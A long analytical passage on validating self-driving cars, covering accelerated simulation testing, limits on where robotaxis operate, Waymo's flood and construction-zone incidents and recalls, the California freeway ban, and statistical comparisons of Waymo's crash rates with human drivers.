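Each run of the main simulated test covered 400 metres of two-lane highway. The car crashed in about one of every 6.3 million tests in ordinary simulated traffic, and in about one of every 310 in the hostile traffic. After the correction, the two crash rates agreed. Estimating the rate to within 30% took 91,000 tests with the new method, or about 23,000 simulated miles, compared with 190 million ordinary tests, or about 47 million miles.

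Feng and colleagues claimed that their method made testing 1,000 to 100,000 times faster. Their simulations gave speed-ups of about 940 to 2,400 times. The 100,000 figure came from tests of a real Lincoln among virtual cars on two test tracks. On one track, 156 runs replaced an estimated 25 million, and on the other, 117 runs replaced an estimated 21 million. The car ran Autoware, an open-source automated driving system.

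These are large reductions, but they apply to crashes of any severity, and the team defined "unbiased" as agreeing on average with its own simulated traffic. The study mainly covered other vehicles and the shape of the road, and the team notes that a full test would also include weather, traffic rules, temporary changes to the road and digital information. A test like this could have run for years without including the floods, closed construction lanes or smoke behind the recent robotaxi recalls.

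### A driving test for the machine

The Michigan group has since developed the idea into a proposed driving test that an outside body could run without access to the car's software. *Behavioral Safety Assessment towards Large-scale Deployment of Autonomous Vehicles, Part I* (Liu, Wang and colleagues, 2026) describes the test, which has two halves. One resembles a human driving test, with set exercises such as responding to a car that cuts in or turning left across traffic. In the other, the car drives complete routes in hostile simulated traffic, so that it may fail in ways that nobody planned. The group also has an open-source simulator, *TeraSim* (2025), which creates whole streets of traffic and for which it again claims a 1,000- to 100,000-fold speed-up.

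*Behavioral Safety Assessment towards Large-scale Deployment of Autonomous Vehicles, Part II* (Liu, Wang and colleagues, 2026) reports that Autoware passed 6 of the 14 exercises and hit the pedestrian in 79% of the cases where one crossed outside a crosswalk. On complete routes, Autoware crashed about once every 330 miles, roughly 1,000 times as often as a human driver.

The routes also uncovered a fault that the exercises would probably have missed. When another vehicle edged into a small roundabout, Autoware planned a new path, hit an error and got stuck. This happened only when the two vehicles were in particular relative positions. Autoware's developers fixed the fault after the team reported it. This is good evidence that simulation can find unknown hazards, at least those that arise from other vehicles' movements.

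To certify a skill from a few dozen cases, Liu and colleagues assume that a car that passes one case will very probably pass others close to it, with a smaller margin for harder cases. A fault that appears only in one exact arrangement of vehicles, like the one above, breaks that assumption.

A car that crashes every 330 miles is a less informative test of the accelerated method, because ordinary simulated driving would also expose it quickly. Feng and colleagues had tried the method on a much safer simulated driver, which crashed about once in 1.6 million miles of highway traffic, and at a simulated German roundabout, where about 3,760 tests replaced 8.9 million. The Michigan team also tested a Tesla on a track, where it passed all ten cases in two exercises. This shows that outsiders can run the test, but ten cases are too few to show that the car is safe.

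### Do simulated failures happen on the road?

In support of their simulator, Liu and colleagues report that its human drivers crashed 2.93 times per million miles, close to the 3.00 in Michigan's crash records. But the team had tuned the simulator to produce this match. Each simulated driver has a small chance of failing to notice a nearby vehicle for a while, and the team repeatedly adjusted the chances of such errors until the mix of crashes resembled the real one. The match shows that the tuning worked, but it is weaker evidence that the simulator would predict crashes correctly in another city, or for a car that makes different mistakes from humans.

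The team also left perception out of the simulated test by giving Autoware the true position of every object instead of sensor data to interpret. The robotaxi that lost track of the back half of a bus could have passed such a test, because its software would have received the bus's correct position. Liu and colleagues acknowledge this gap and suggest adding simulated sensors, which would need checking against real ones.

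Newer simulators use generative AI to invent crashes, and checking them raises similar problems. *Human Behavior-Informed Crash Scenario Generation with Real-World Crash Priors* (2026) presents CrashSim, which closely reproduces the real mix of crash types. That mix is one of its inputs, though the developers say CrashSim relies mainly on the details of each scene. *Diffusion Models for Safety Validation of Autonomous Driving Systems* (2025) compares its generated failures with a "true" set that also comes from simulation. Such tools can help find faults, but a generated crash does not show how often that crash would happen on a road.

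A better check is to run comparable scenarios on the road and in the simulator. In an illustration by Zhao and colleagues, a car has 17 near misses in 500 road scenarios (3.4%) and 45 in 2,000 simulated ones (2.25%). They require 95% confidence that the two rates differ by less than two percentage points, but these results give only 83%. Doubling the number of simulated runs raises the confidence to 91%. An improved simulator produces 58 near misses in 2,000 runs (2.9%) and meets the requirement.

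The developer can now run the simulator 50,000 times and estimate that the simulated near-miss rate is between 2.7% and 3.0%. The 500 road scenarios are consistent with a much wider range, from about 1.8% to 5.0%. Running more simulations would narrow the simulated estimate but add no evidence from the road.

For crashes, the comparison is much weaker. If the real crash rate is one in a million scenarios, 500 road scenarios will almost certainly contain no crashes, and a simulator in which the car can never crash would match them perfectly. Zhao and colleagues recognise this problem and would combine the comparison with evidence about how well the simulator models physics and how carefully its developers built it, but they leave the mathematics for later work. They also point out that missing a real hazard is worse than simulating a crash that could never happen, because the missed hazard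 may kill someone while the impossible crash wastes an engineer's time.

*The Reality Gap in Automated Driving Systems Testing* (Lambertenghi, Weissl and colleagues, 2026) reviewed 235 studies of the differences between simulated and real driving. Of these, 94% measured or checked the match in some way, but only 61 studies combined different types of measure, such as what the sensors detect, how the car moves and whether it crashes. Earlier experiments cited in the review found that failures in simulation only partly carried over to physical vehicles, and that different simulators could give different results for the same system. Making the images more realistic doesn't necessarily help, because a visible flaw may have no effect on the car's driving, while an invisible one may change the result.

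A single simulator can give different results when it runs the same scenario twice. *SimFusion* (2026), which combines simpler simulators with more detailed ones, had to rerun scenarios when the detailed simulators gave inconsistent results. If a test ends in a crash once and a safe stop the next time, the cause may be a fault in the car or only a fault in the simulator's timing. *Fail2Drive* (2026), a simulated test of how well driving software copes with unfamiliar situations, does not claim that its results carry over directly to the road.

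Simulators have to be checked under specific conditions, such as rain. *From Nominal Intensity to Equivalent Rainfall* (2026) proposes comparing artificial rain with real rain by how it falls and how it affects perception, because two showers with the same rainfall in millimetres per hour may affect a sensor differently. A simulator that is reliable for cut-ins on a dry road could therefore be misleading for the same cut-ins in a storm.

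Engineers seem to treat simulation as one source of evidence among several. Song, Gao and colleagues (2026) interviewed nine practitioners at nine companies in six countries for *In the Driver's Seat*. The practitioners used simulation to run large numbers of tests and to test dangerous situations, then used real hardware, test tracks and public roads to check for problems such as communication delays and sensor effects. They had no settled way to decide when they had enough evidence. The sample was small and consisted mostly of the researchers' contacts, so it can't represent the whole industry, but the practitioners' caution is consistent with the published research.

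A more convincing check would be to publish, before a robotaxi fleet enters a new city, a prediction of how often and in what ways its vehicles will crash there. At the human rate of one reported crash per 530,000 miles, the fleet would have about 19 crashes in 10 million miles, enough to expose a badly wrong prediction. Checking a prediction about deaths would still take hundreds of millions of miles.

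## Can limiting where a system operates close the open world?

Developers can also reduce the testing a car needs by restricting where and when it drives. If it never leaves a few square miles of dry, quiet streets, nobody has to test it on freeways or in snow. Robotaxi companies all do this by defining an operational design domain (ODD). With narrow enough limits, the road might become almost as predictable as a fenced factory cell.

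### Writing the limits

ISO 34503, an international standard for describing ODDs, divides driving conditions into three groups. Scenery includes the type of road, its junctions and surface, and temporary structures such as roadworks. Environmental conditions include rain, fog and light. Dynamic elements are the other road users and the car's own movement. A city robotaxi's ODD might allow streets with speed limits up to 45 mph inside a mapped area, by day or night and in moderate rain, but exclude freeways, snow and unpaved tracks.

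Whoever writes the ODD has to decide how to treat conditions that nobody listed. If the car is allowed to drive in any condition not expressly excluded, it might drive into smoke because nobody thought of smoke. If it is allowed to drive only in listed conditions, smoke is off limits, but the car still has to recognise that it is in smoke.

Some limits are easy to check. Before a trip begins, the routing software can compare every stretch of road with a map of permitted roads, whose outer edge is called a geofence. Weather is harder to check, but staff can watch forecasts and suspend service, and the car's sensors measure rain and visibility. For most other things, the car depends on its own perception. Braking gently, at 3 m/s², it takes about 53 metres to stop from 40 mph and about 141 metres from 65 mph, so to stop comfortably it has to recognise deep water or a row of cones from farther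 away than that.

A car that can't continue safely should reach a minimal risk condition, a stable state that is usually a stop. Under SAE J3016, the standard that defines the levels of driving automation, a car designed to work without a driver has to do this without human help. The best option might be to leave at the next exit and park. If the car can't get that far, it can pull onto the shoulder. If there is no shoulder, or its sensors have failed, it may have to stop in its lane. Stopping in the lane is simplest for the software but leaves the car where other vehicles can hit it. Remote assistance staff can sometimes get the car moving again by suggesting a path, but otherwise someone has to retrieve it.

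### Why a smaller world is easier to test

If an ODD cuts the possible values for each of ten driving factors from ten to three, the number of combinations falls from ten billion to 59,049, and a simulator running one per second would finish them in about 16 hours. Test cars can also pass every junction in a small area thousands of times, which gives the developer a much more representative sample of that area. Excluding freeways removes every freeway scenario from the total when engineers add up the risk from each scenario.

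Taken far enough, this plainly works. Driverless trains have carried passengers around airports since the 1970s, on tracks that nobody else can drive onto.

However, a narrower ODD does not shorten RAND's mileage test, because the distance required depends on the acceptable death rate, not on the variety of roads. An ODD limited to interstates would need roughly twice as many miles without a death, because the benchmark, the death rate for human drivers, is lower there. A narrower ODD does reduce the number of different situations to examine, but that helps only if the car stays within its limits and the excluded hazards do not occur there.

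### A car on the wrong road

In October 2025, Waymo was still testing freeway driving and had cleared only some of its cars to drive on freeways. On a rainy Saturday morning, a routing error sent an uncleared car onto US 101, just south of the Golden Gate Bridge. The car could not continue, so it stopped in the right-hand lane about 30 metres past the entrance ramp, where there was no shoulder. Understanding AI's *Human drivers keep crashing into Waymos* (2026) reports that four vehicles got round it safely. After two minutes and 18 seconds, an SUV coming off the ramp tried to pass and collided with a pickup truck in the next lane. The pickup broke through a steel railing and fell more than 15 feet onto the road below. Two people in it complained of back pain but declined to go to hospital.

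The limit was very simple, and engineers can find this kind of routing error by checking every possible route against a list of permitted roads. The car's response is more troubling. It stopped after leaving its ODD, roughly as the theory prescribes, and the stop created the hazard. Driving on to the next exit might have been safer, even though Waymo had not cleared the car for freeways, but a rule that assumes the car cannot drive outside its ODD forbids this.

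Something similar happened in Miami in March 2026, according to a passenger's post on Reddit. Roadworks brought a Waymo car to the edge of its geofence, where it braked hard and stopped diagonally across a freeway on-ramp. It stayed there for 45 minutes, with other cars swerving round it, until a tow truck came. Waymo conceded that the event "did not meet our standard for operational excellence".

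Limiting where a vehicle may drive can also rule out its only way around an obstacle. In April 2024, a Waymo returning to its San Francisco depot came to a road closure at a ramp onto Highway 101 and pulled over among the cones. Its only other route was the freeway, which the company did not yet let its cars use without a driver. Five more Waymos and several human drivers followed it into the closure, and clearing the lanes took up to half an hour (The San Francisco Standard, *Waymo, newly unleashed on freeways, causes chaos on 101 ramp*, 2024).

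Cruise's robotaxi dragged a pedestrian because it moved after a crash, but staying put after a stop isn't always right either. In Scottsdale, Arizona, in November 2025, a teenager got out of a moving Waymo, which braked hard, ran over his foot and stood on it for more than eight minutes. Understanding AI looked at 78 serious crashes involving driverless Waymos and concluded that when the cars made mistakes, they were almost always too cautious.

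### When every car stops at once

A single stopped car is usually a nuisance, but in December 2025 San Francisco had hundreds of stops on the same day. A substation fire had cut power to more than 137,000 customers and put out traffic lights across the city. The fullest account here is GSMinfo's *Згасли світлофори — і роботаксі завмерли*, a Ukrainian summary of a Fast Company investigation.

Waymo had foreseen that traffic lights might fail, and its cars were supposed to stop at dead lights and take turns with other traffic, so the outage did not put them outside their operating limits. Many stopped and stayed put anyway, as they do when a situation is unclear, and the remote assistance staff received more requests than they could handle. Six cars blocked a junction at Fisherman's Wharf and seven blocked a road at Alamo Square. One car held up an ambulance for 40 minutes, and firefighters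 on their way to the substation lost several minutes moving another car.

Emergency dispatchers phoned Waymo 31 times and spent nearly three hours on the line. Waymo suspended its service after Mayor Daniel Lurie demanded it. It emerged at public hearings that Waymos had stopped for two minutes or more nearly 1,600 times that day, and that people had to clear about 60 of the cars from the roads by hand.

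Remote assistance can fail suddenly when many cars need help at once. In a hypothetical fleet of 1,000 cars, if each car sends one request an hour and each request takes a minute to answer, about 17 people can keep up. If a blackout disables traffic lights and every car sends 12 requests an hour, the company needs 200 people. Staffing for an ordinary hour therefore works only while the cars need help at different times. Judging the minimal risk condition one car at a time likewise misses the risk that a fleet of stopped cars poses to an ambulance.

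The city has since begun putting geofences around big events to keep robotaxis out. That is sensible for a fireworks display, whose time and place are known beforehand, but the city can't set up a geofence in advance for an unexpected event such as a substation fire.

### Water on a permitted road

In April 2026, a Waymo in San Antonio drove into floodwater that its sensors had detected, on a road the company allowed it to use. The water washed the car off the road, according to Texas Public Radio's *Waymo and Tesla brought driverless cars to San Antonio in 2026* (2026).

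Waymo narrowed the ODD that same day, according to its chronology in NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E026* (2026). It changed its "approved scope of operation" to exclude times and places with a higher risk of flooding on faster roads, using weather controls and map changes while it worked on a permanent fix.

A month later, videos showed two Waymos stopping in floodwater in Atlanta after a rainstorm. They may have been on slower streets that the restriction did not cover, or the restriction may have failed on a street it did cover. Waymo had believed it could fix the software without interrupting service, according to the Dallas Observer's *Waymo suspends robotaxi operation in Dallas following scrutiny over software, safety*, but it then paused service in six cities in Texas, Georgia and Tennessee. By October, Waymo said it had fixed the problem.

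A company that restricts service to keep its cars away from floods has to rely on forecasts, which miss some floods and predict others that never come. Suppose storms flood part of a city's permitted network ten times a year. If the forecast catches eight of the floods, with three false alarms for every correct warning, the company would suspend service 32 times and still have cars on the road for two floods. It could catch more floods by suspending service more readily, but it would lose more business, and passengers would travel through the same rain in other cars.

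### Cones on the freeway

Waymo opened freeway rides to the public in the San Francisco Bay Area, Los Angeles and Phoenix in November 2025. Its chronology in NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E035* (2026) lists one event on 11 April 2026 and five on 19 April in which cars in Phoenix drove past ramp closure signs into construction zones. The highway authorities had planned these closures. Waymo's Field Safety Committee restricted freeway driving until the company had improved how it learned of closures and how the cars responded to them.

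On 18 May, seven Waymos in the Bay Area drove between the cones into closed lanes where construction was under way. The committee met the next day and restricted freeway driving again. Elliot Slade, a passenger, told CBS News that during a ride that month, he and his fiancée thought they were going to die. He said their robotaxi sped up as it passed construction signs and flashing lights, with police in pursuit, then left the freeway for a residential neighbourhood.

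Waymo's Safety Board decided on 8 June to recall 3,871 cars, and the company began installing new software on 16 June. The update improved how the cars recognised construction zones, gave those zones more weight against other freeway hazards, and made a car slow down if it might be in one. Waymo also changed its operations to identify planned closures better and to let remote assistance do more if a car entered one.

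According to the filing, Waymo returned to freeways on 25 June, nine days after the first installations. News outlets put the return a month later. Holt (2026) reported it on 29 July in *Waymos are starting to run on freeways again*. The earlier date may refer to driving without paying passengers. Waymo added freeways in Austin in September.

The incursions resumed in the autumn. Waymo's later recall documents record eight closed-lane incidents between 1 October and 6 November, according to Rivers (2026), in *Waymo Issues Two Important Safety Recalls On The Same Day*. On 5 November, three cars entered an active construction closure on US 101 near Burlingame. The next day, during the police traffic break on Interstate 280 in San Francisco, a Waymo drove past the stopped vehicles and briefly onto the shoulder. It stayed back only after several officers blocked its path with their cruisers.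 Three more closed-lane incidents followed on 9 November.

On 11 November the California DMV barred Waymo from operating or testing driverless cars on any freeway in the state. It stressed that the latest incidents had come after an earlier restriction and after Waymo had taken corrective action. The order became public six days later. *Waymo suspends all driverless taxi rides on freeways after ban in California* (Kelety, 2026) reported that on the day of the order Waymo paused freeway rides in all five markets where it offered them. Waymo kept testing on freeways with trained staff behind the wheel.

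Under rules it had adopted on 28 April, the DMV could restrict Waymo's freeway driving without stopping its service on city streets, in effect narrowing the fleet's ODD. Freedom Bunker's *Waymo Pulls Robotaxis Off Freeways Nationwide* (2026) explains that the rules let the department impose targeted restrictions on a driverless fleet for public safety, and let police cite companies for their cars' traffic violations. When California acted against Cruise in 2023, it suspended the company's driverless permits altogether. A regulator that can only suspend permits may hesitate to do so when a fleet has a good crash record.

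Waymo filed two more recalls on 19 November, each apparently covering its whole fleet of 4,488 cars. One concerned closed freeway lanes. Waymo had no permanent fix for this by the end of the month, so the interim remedy was to keep the cars off freeways. The other concerned the crash in which a car lost sight of a police officer directing traffic. TecnoAndroid's *Waymo, doppio richiamo per 4.488 robotaxi* dates that crash to 8 May. Waymo finished updating the software to address it on 6 November, the day of the incident on Interstate 280.

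### Roads stay put and events don't

A company can be fairly sure that its cars will stay off a freeway it has removed from its map. It can't exclude floods this way, mainly because they are temporary and can start with little warning.

| Condition | How long it lasts | How a company can keep cars away |
|---|---|---|
| Freeway | Decades | Take it off the map |
| Planned roadworks | Days to months | Add closures to the map, if the notices are accurate |
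| Fireworks display | Hours, with notice | Set up a temporary geofence |
| Flood | Hours, with little notice | Suspend service on a forecast, or rely on the car |
| Police traffic break | Minutes, with no notice | Rely on the car |

A map works well for the conditions at the top of the table. The routing error on US 101 was a failure of that method, but an ordinary one that a developer can fix and test. For the conditions at the bottom, the limit depends on the car's own perception and judgment. If the ODD excludes floods, the developer must still test how the car behaves around water, because the car has to recognise a flood to stay out of it and then find somewhere safe to stop. The developer can also exclude only events that somebody has thought of, so limiting the ODD narrows the open world but does not close it.

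Fixed limits reduce the harm that such events cause. A car at 65 mph has nearly seven times the kinetic energy it has at 25 mph, so mistaking a row of cones for a gap is far more dangerous on a freeway than on a city street. But taking Waymo off freeways doesn't remove the weakness, because city streets have cones and police officers too. Police in Austin told Fast Company that robotaxis had driven into areas that officers had closed off.

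The narrower ODD also makes the service less useful. Without freeways, rides in California can take different routes, last longer and cost more relative to Uber or Lyft, according to Engadget's *Waymo is pausing all freeway rides* (2026). Philip Koopman, who welcomed the DMV's firmness, told the New York Times that losing freeways is a real problem for the airport business, according to WFTV's *Waymo suspends all driverless taxi rides on US freeways* (2026). The restriction may also reduce safety, because interstates are safer per mile than other roads for human drivers. That may not hold for robotaxis, but moving trips from freeways to streets full of pedestrians is not automatically safer.

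### Narrowing after a failure

Waymo presents all this as its safety process working properly. In June the company said it had found a weakness around construction zones, voluntarily pulled back its freeway service while it developed a fix, and told regulators before filing the recall, according to Auto Connected Car News' *Waymo Calls Robotaxis Off Freeways Due to Construction Zone Entries* (2026). Engadget's *Waymo recalls robotaxis after they drove into closed freeway lanes* reports that the company described the November recalls as "standard steps" to refine its technology as it enters more complex environments.

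A company that starts with narrow limits, widens them carefully and tightens them at the first sign of trouble exposes the public to much less risk than one that releases its cars everywhere. Waymo reported no collisions or injuries from the closed-lane incidents, and it restricted its cars on the day of the San Antonio flood. A company can take its whole fleet off the freeway overnight, but nobody could do that with every human driver who misreads roadworks.

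But the retreats came after cars had driven into water or among construction workers. When a company sets its limits in response to what it learns from failures on the road, those limits can't be evidence before release that the car will be safe inside them.

The method also depends on good evidence before widening the limits again, and Waymo evidently didn't have enough for freeways. Its June filing lists 13 entries into closed freeway areas in the 38 days to 18 May, and the November documents list 11 in the 40 days to 9 November. Those counts may not be comparable, and the rate per mile could have fallen a good deal because Waymo had more cars and more freeways by the autumn. To judge the fix, a regulator would need to know how many closures the cars passed correctly.

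Waymo could gather better evidence with safety drivers on board. To show with 95% confidence that its cars enter fewer than one in 10,000 of the closures they pass, it would need about 30,000 consecutive passes without an entry. With 100 test cars each passing five closures a night, that would take 60 nights, assuming the closures were varied enough to be a fair sample and the software stayed the same. An ODD can make validation manageable for a hazard that is already known.

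Before it lifts the order, the DMV wants broader evidence that Waymo's driverless cars can detect and respond to construction zones, emergency vehicles and other roadway situations. Sixty nights of testing with cones might show that the cars can handle construction zones, but nobody can plan tests for "other roadway situations" without first deciding what they are.

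## What does the robotaxi record show, and how much does it prove?

Waymo is the only American robotaxi company that publishes enough data for outsiders to work out how often its driverless cars crash. Every operator has to report crashes to the federal government, but none has to report mileage. *Waymo’s driverless cars crash less often than people* (2026), from the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS), a research body funded by American car insurers, reports that only Waymo volunteers its mileage. By the end of June 2026, Waymo's cars had covered 271.3 million miles without a human driver: 92.1 million in Phoenix, 82.4 million in the San Francisco Bay Area, 67.1 million in Los Angeles, 21.1 million in Austin and 8.6 million in Atlanta. Waymo reports 0.01 crashes with a serious or fatal injury per million miles, compared with 0.21 for human drivers in the same areas. For crashes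 with any injury, the figures are 0.67 and 3.77.

### Three crashes instead of 58

The counts behind those rates can be calculated from the published percentages. Waymo's cars were in 3 crashes that seriously injured or killed someone, where average human drivers would have been in about 58. They were in about 183 crashes with any reported injury, compared with about 1,024 expected for human drivers.

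Three crashes is a small count, and it could be low by luck. An exact Poisson calculation gives the range of long-run averages that could plausibly have produced a given count. For 3 crashes, the 95% range is 0.6 to 8.8, and even 8.8 would be 85% below the human figure. For 183 injury crashes, the range is 157 to 212, or 85% to 79% below the corresponding human figure. Both comparisons treat the human figure as exact, so they account for luck in the crash counts but not for a badly chosen benchmark.

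The results for single cities are weaker evidence. Waymo reports 100% fewer serious crashes in Atlanta, but average human drivers would be expected to have only about 1.9 there over the same distance, and they would have had none about 15% of the time. Waymo's record of no serious crashes in Austin is better evidence, because human drivers would have matched it by luck only about 3% of the time.

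Waymo's earlier figures, with data through December 2025, showed 82% fewer injury crashes than human drivers would have had, the same reduction as now. In the first half of 2026, its cars had about 64 injury crashes, where human drivers would have had about 360. So the injury rate held steady while the fleet grew quickly. The count of serious crashes was already 3 at the end of 2025, which implies that the next six months added none. The true number may be higher, because Waymo counts a crash as serious only when a police report confirms it, and marks the crash "unknown" if it cannot get the report in time. If three unknown cases later turned out to be serious, the reduction in serious crashes would still be about 90%.

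### Building the human benchmark

Waymo calculates crash rates for human drivers from state records of crashes reported to the police. It counts the crashes involving passenger vehicles on surface streets (all roads except freeways) and divides the total by official estimates of how far people drove on the same kinds of road.

The human figure counts crashed vehicles rather than crashes, because Waymo's record counts each of its own cars that crashes. If two cars each drive 100 miles and then hit each other, that is one crash per 200 miles but one crashed vehicle per 100 miles. Police-reported crashes involve 1.8 vehicles on average, so counting crashes would understate the human rate and show Waymo with 68% fewer injury crashes instead of 82%.

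A federal study estimated that 32% of injury crashes go unreported, so Waymo divides its human benchmark for injury crashes by 0.68, which raises it by 47%. Without this correction, the reduction in injury crashes would be 74%. The 32% is a national estimate and may be wrong for San Francisco or Phoenix. Waymo makes no correction for serious crashes or crashes that inflate an airbag. Some of these probably go unreported too, so those benchmarks may slightly understate how often human drivers have such crashes.

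Waymo also weights the benchmark by location. If its cars do a tenth of their driving in one district, that district's human crash rate makes up a tenth of the benchmark. This is fair in principle, since crashes are more frequent in dense districts, where a robotaxi company finds most of its customers. Waymo publishes the weights, so others can repeat the calculation. It cannot weight by time of day, because the official mileage figures are annual averages. Crash rates are higher late at night, so a fleet that operates then probably looks a little worse than it should.

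The comparison counts a crash only if something touched the Waymo. Police records also omit vehicles that weren't hit, so the rule treats both sides alike. But it leaves out any crash that a badly placed robotaxi causes between other vehicles, as when a pickup fell from US 101 after an SUV tried to pass a stopped Waymo. The comparison also excludes freeway crashes, so it would have left that one out anyway, and Waymo's figures provide no evidence about the freeway driving that California stopped in November.

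Waymos often drive with nobody inside to injure. This explains some of the reduction in injuries, but probably not much, because a Waymo's airbags inflate whether or not anyone is on board, and crashes with an airbag inflating in any vehicle also fell by 82%. Empty trips also add driving, which rates per mile don't account for. If a robotaxi drove one empty mile for every mile with a passenger, it would have 64% fewer injury crashes per passenger-carrying mile than the human benchmark, instead of 82% fewer.

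### A check by the insurers' institute

In *Rise of the machines*, IIHS researchers Teoh, Kidd and Riexinger (2026) avoided the correction for unreported crashes by discarding self-driving crashes so minor that an ordinary driver would not have told the police. They began with 1,692 federal reports from July 2021 to December 2024. Removing duplicates left 977 incidents, and removing those that were off public roads, under manual control or not really crashes left 736 they could judge. Only 22% of these seemed worth reporting to the police. That is believable, since Waymo says 41% of its reported collisions with other vehicles or objects changed a vehicle's speed by less than 1 mph.

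Waymo's driverless cars had 64 of the remaining crashes in about 50 million miles, or 1.28 per million miles. Human drivers in the same urban areas had 4.06 per million miles, so Waymo's rate was 68% lower, with a 95% range of 60% to 75%. Its injury crash rate was 81% lower.

The judgments were subjective. Of the 64 crashes, the researchers were confident about 25 and marked the other 39 "maybe". They counted the maybes against Waymo, and leaving them out would have made its rate 88% lower. They also compared their judgments with whether the reports showed signs of police involvement. Those signs appeared in 68% of the crashes they were confident about and 16% of those they had discarded.

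Nobody was inside the Waymo in 31 of the 64 crashes. Six of those 31 crashes caused an injury or left it unclear whether anyone was hurt, compared with 15 of the 33 crashes with people on board. If the empty cars had carried people and had the same proportion of such crashes as the occupied cars, the total would have been about 29 instead of 21. That would have narrowed Waymo's advantage but left most of it.

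Estimates of how Waymo compares with human drivers differ widely in San Francisco. Teoh and colleagues found that its crash rate there was 35% lower, while Waymo's current figures show 90% fewer injury crashes. The two estimates cover different crashes and years, but they also use very different human benchmarks. Waymo's benchmark is 6.71 injury crashes per million miles, and IIHS's is 1.27. Without its correction for unreported crashes, Waymo's would be about 4.6, still 3.6 times as high as IIHS's.

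Much of that gap probably comes from geography. The IIHS figure covers the whole urban area, including Oakland, while Waymo's cars drove mostly in crowded San Francisco. The official estimate of human mileage in the area also jumped by 29% in 2024, possibly because of an error, which lowered the calculated human crash rate. Neither explanation establishes exactly how much of the gap is legitimate. If IIHS's rate, corrected for unreported crashes, replaced Waymo's benchmark, the current reduction in San Francisco would be about 64%.

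Waymo's cars have fewer injury crashes than human drivers on either benchmark, but the size of the advantage depends heavily on which streets the benchmark represents. Differences in the human benchmark also explain most of the variation in Waymo's advantage between cities. Waymo's injury rate ranges only from 0.52 per million miles in Austin to 0.86 in Los Angeles, while the human benchmark ranges from 1.95 in Phoenix to 6.71 in San Francisco.

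### How independent is the other evidence?

*Comparison of Waymo Rider-Only Crash Rates by Crash Type to Human Benchmarks* (Kusano, Scanlon and colleagues) covers Waymo's first 56.7 million rider-only miles, through January 2025. Waymo's vehicles had significantly fewer crashes per mile than human drivers on all three of the study's measures: any injury, airbag deployment and serious injury. None of the 11 crash types was significantly more common than for human drivers. The study passed peer review at *Traffic Injury Prevention*, but Waymo's own research team wrote it. Reviewers can check the method, but they don't usually audit the mileage or reinvestigate the crashes.

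The assessors at IIHS are not completely separate from Waymo either. Teoh and Kidd helped write a checklist for studies of this kind with several Waymo researchers. Such collaboration is normal in a small field, and a shared checklist makes results easier to compare, but it could also lead both groups to overlook the same problem.

A study by Waymo and Swiss Re, a company that insures other insurers, used liability claims instead of police reports. It found that over 25.3 million miles, Waymo had 88% fewer property damage claims and 92% fewer injury claims than human drivers would have had. NBC Bay Area reported that some traffic safety experts had cautioned against drawing firm conclusions from so few miles. The study also compared Waymo with drivers of cars from model years 2018 to 2021 and found almost the same reductions, 86% and 90%. Newer bodywork and driver assistance therefore seem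 to explain little of Waymo's advantage.

Insurance claims don't capture every crash. A liability insurer generally pays when its customer was responsible, so if another car hits a Waymo at a red light, there may be no claim against Waymo. Claims are therefore useful for checking how often the software is to blame, but they are a poor measure of how many people get hurt in crashes involving Waymo's cars.

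### Being hit from behind

Most of the reduction comes from a few types of crash. This table gives Waymo's figures for crashes with any injury. It leaves out head-on and reversing crashes between vehicles, so the columns don't add up to the full totals.

| Type of crash | Expected from human drivers | Waymo | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Vehicles meeting at an intersection | 404 | 15 | −96% |
| Rear-end | 169 | 88 | −48% |
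| Pedestrian | 93 | 7 | −93% |
| Single vehicle | 72 | 2 | −97% |
| Vehicles side by side | 68 | 12 | −82% |
| Cyclist | 65 | 9 | −86% |
| Later impact in a crash already under way | 55 | 23 | −59% |
| Motorcyclist | 43 | 8 | −82% |
| Other | 20 | 3 | −85% |

Intersections account for nearly half of the injury crashes avoided. Pedestrians, cyclists and motorcyclists also do much better. This partly meets Koopman's demand that no identifiable group of road users should face more risk, but the figures do not separate children, wheelchair users or construction workers from everyone else.

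Waymo's record is weakest on rear-end crashes, which make up nearly half of its injury crashes. Those violent enough to set off an airbag fell by only 41%, from 57 expected to 34. When one human driver rear-ends another, one car strikes and the other is struck, so human drivers would be the ones struck in about 85 of the 169 expected rear-end crashes. Waymo's cars very rarely run into the vehicle ahead. If nearly all of their 88 rear-end crashes involved another driver hitting the Waymo, then Waymos were hit from behind about as often as human-driven cars, and the whole improvement came from Waymos not hitting other vehicles.

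Teoh and colleagues found slightly better results in the earlier data. Waymos struck another vehicle from behind 91% less often than human drivers did, and other vehicles struck them 40% less often. But the second figure is based on 13 crashes, too few to show a real difference.

Understanding AI reviewed 78 driverless Waymo crashes from August 2025 to March 2026, all of which caused an injury or inflated an airbag. In 48, another vehicle hit the Waymo from behind, and in half of those the Waymo was waiting at a stop sign or traffic light. In another 12, someone hit a stopped Waymo from a different direction. One SUV driver apparently did so on purpose, reversing into the car twice. In 12 more, someone hit a moving Waymo, and in two nobody touched the Waymo. The remaining four were hard to assign.

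A self-driving car can do little about a driver behind it who fails to stop at a red light, but it can make such crashes more likely by braking unexpectedly. One Waymo stopped because it detected "a potential nearby emergency vehicle", which may not have existed, and the car behind ran into it. Another had begun to move when it stopped again and turned on its hazard lights, for reasons Waymo did not give. In Palo Alto, a cyclist crossing against a red light hit the side of a Waymo that had stopped in the crosswalk during a right turn to give way to the cyclist, though it might have been safer for the car to keep going.

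Waymo wrote all 78 accounts, and other people at the scene might have described some of the events differently. But the pattern fits the crash statistics. Bryant Walker Smith, a law professor, suggested to Understanding AI that a stop could be judged by whether it was lawful or by whether a taxi would have stopped there. A Waymo hit by another vehicle in a San Francisco "no stopping" zone would fail the first test but might well pass the second.

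### Has Waymo driven far enough to say anything about deaths?

Waymo does not publish a separate rate for fatal crashes because, it says, it has not yet driven enough miles for a statistically significant result. Its category of serious injury "or worse" includes deaths, so at most 3 of its crashes can have been fatal, unless a case is still waiting for a police report. At least one was fatal, a September 2025 collision in which a motorcyclist ran into the back of a Waymo. Teoh and colleagues found no fatal crash involving any company's self-driving vehicles in federal reports from July 2021 to the end of 2024.

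In the cities and years of IIHS's study, human drivers were involved in fatal crashes 4,895 times over about 222 billion miles of surface streets, or 2.2 times per 100 million miles. At that rate, they would have been involved in about 6 fatal crashes over Waymo's 271.3 million miles. This is a better comparison than the usual figure of about 1.2 American road deaths per 100 million miles, which counts people instead of vehicles and includes freeways, where driving is safer per mile.

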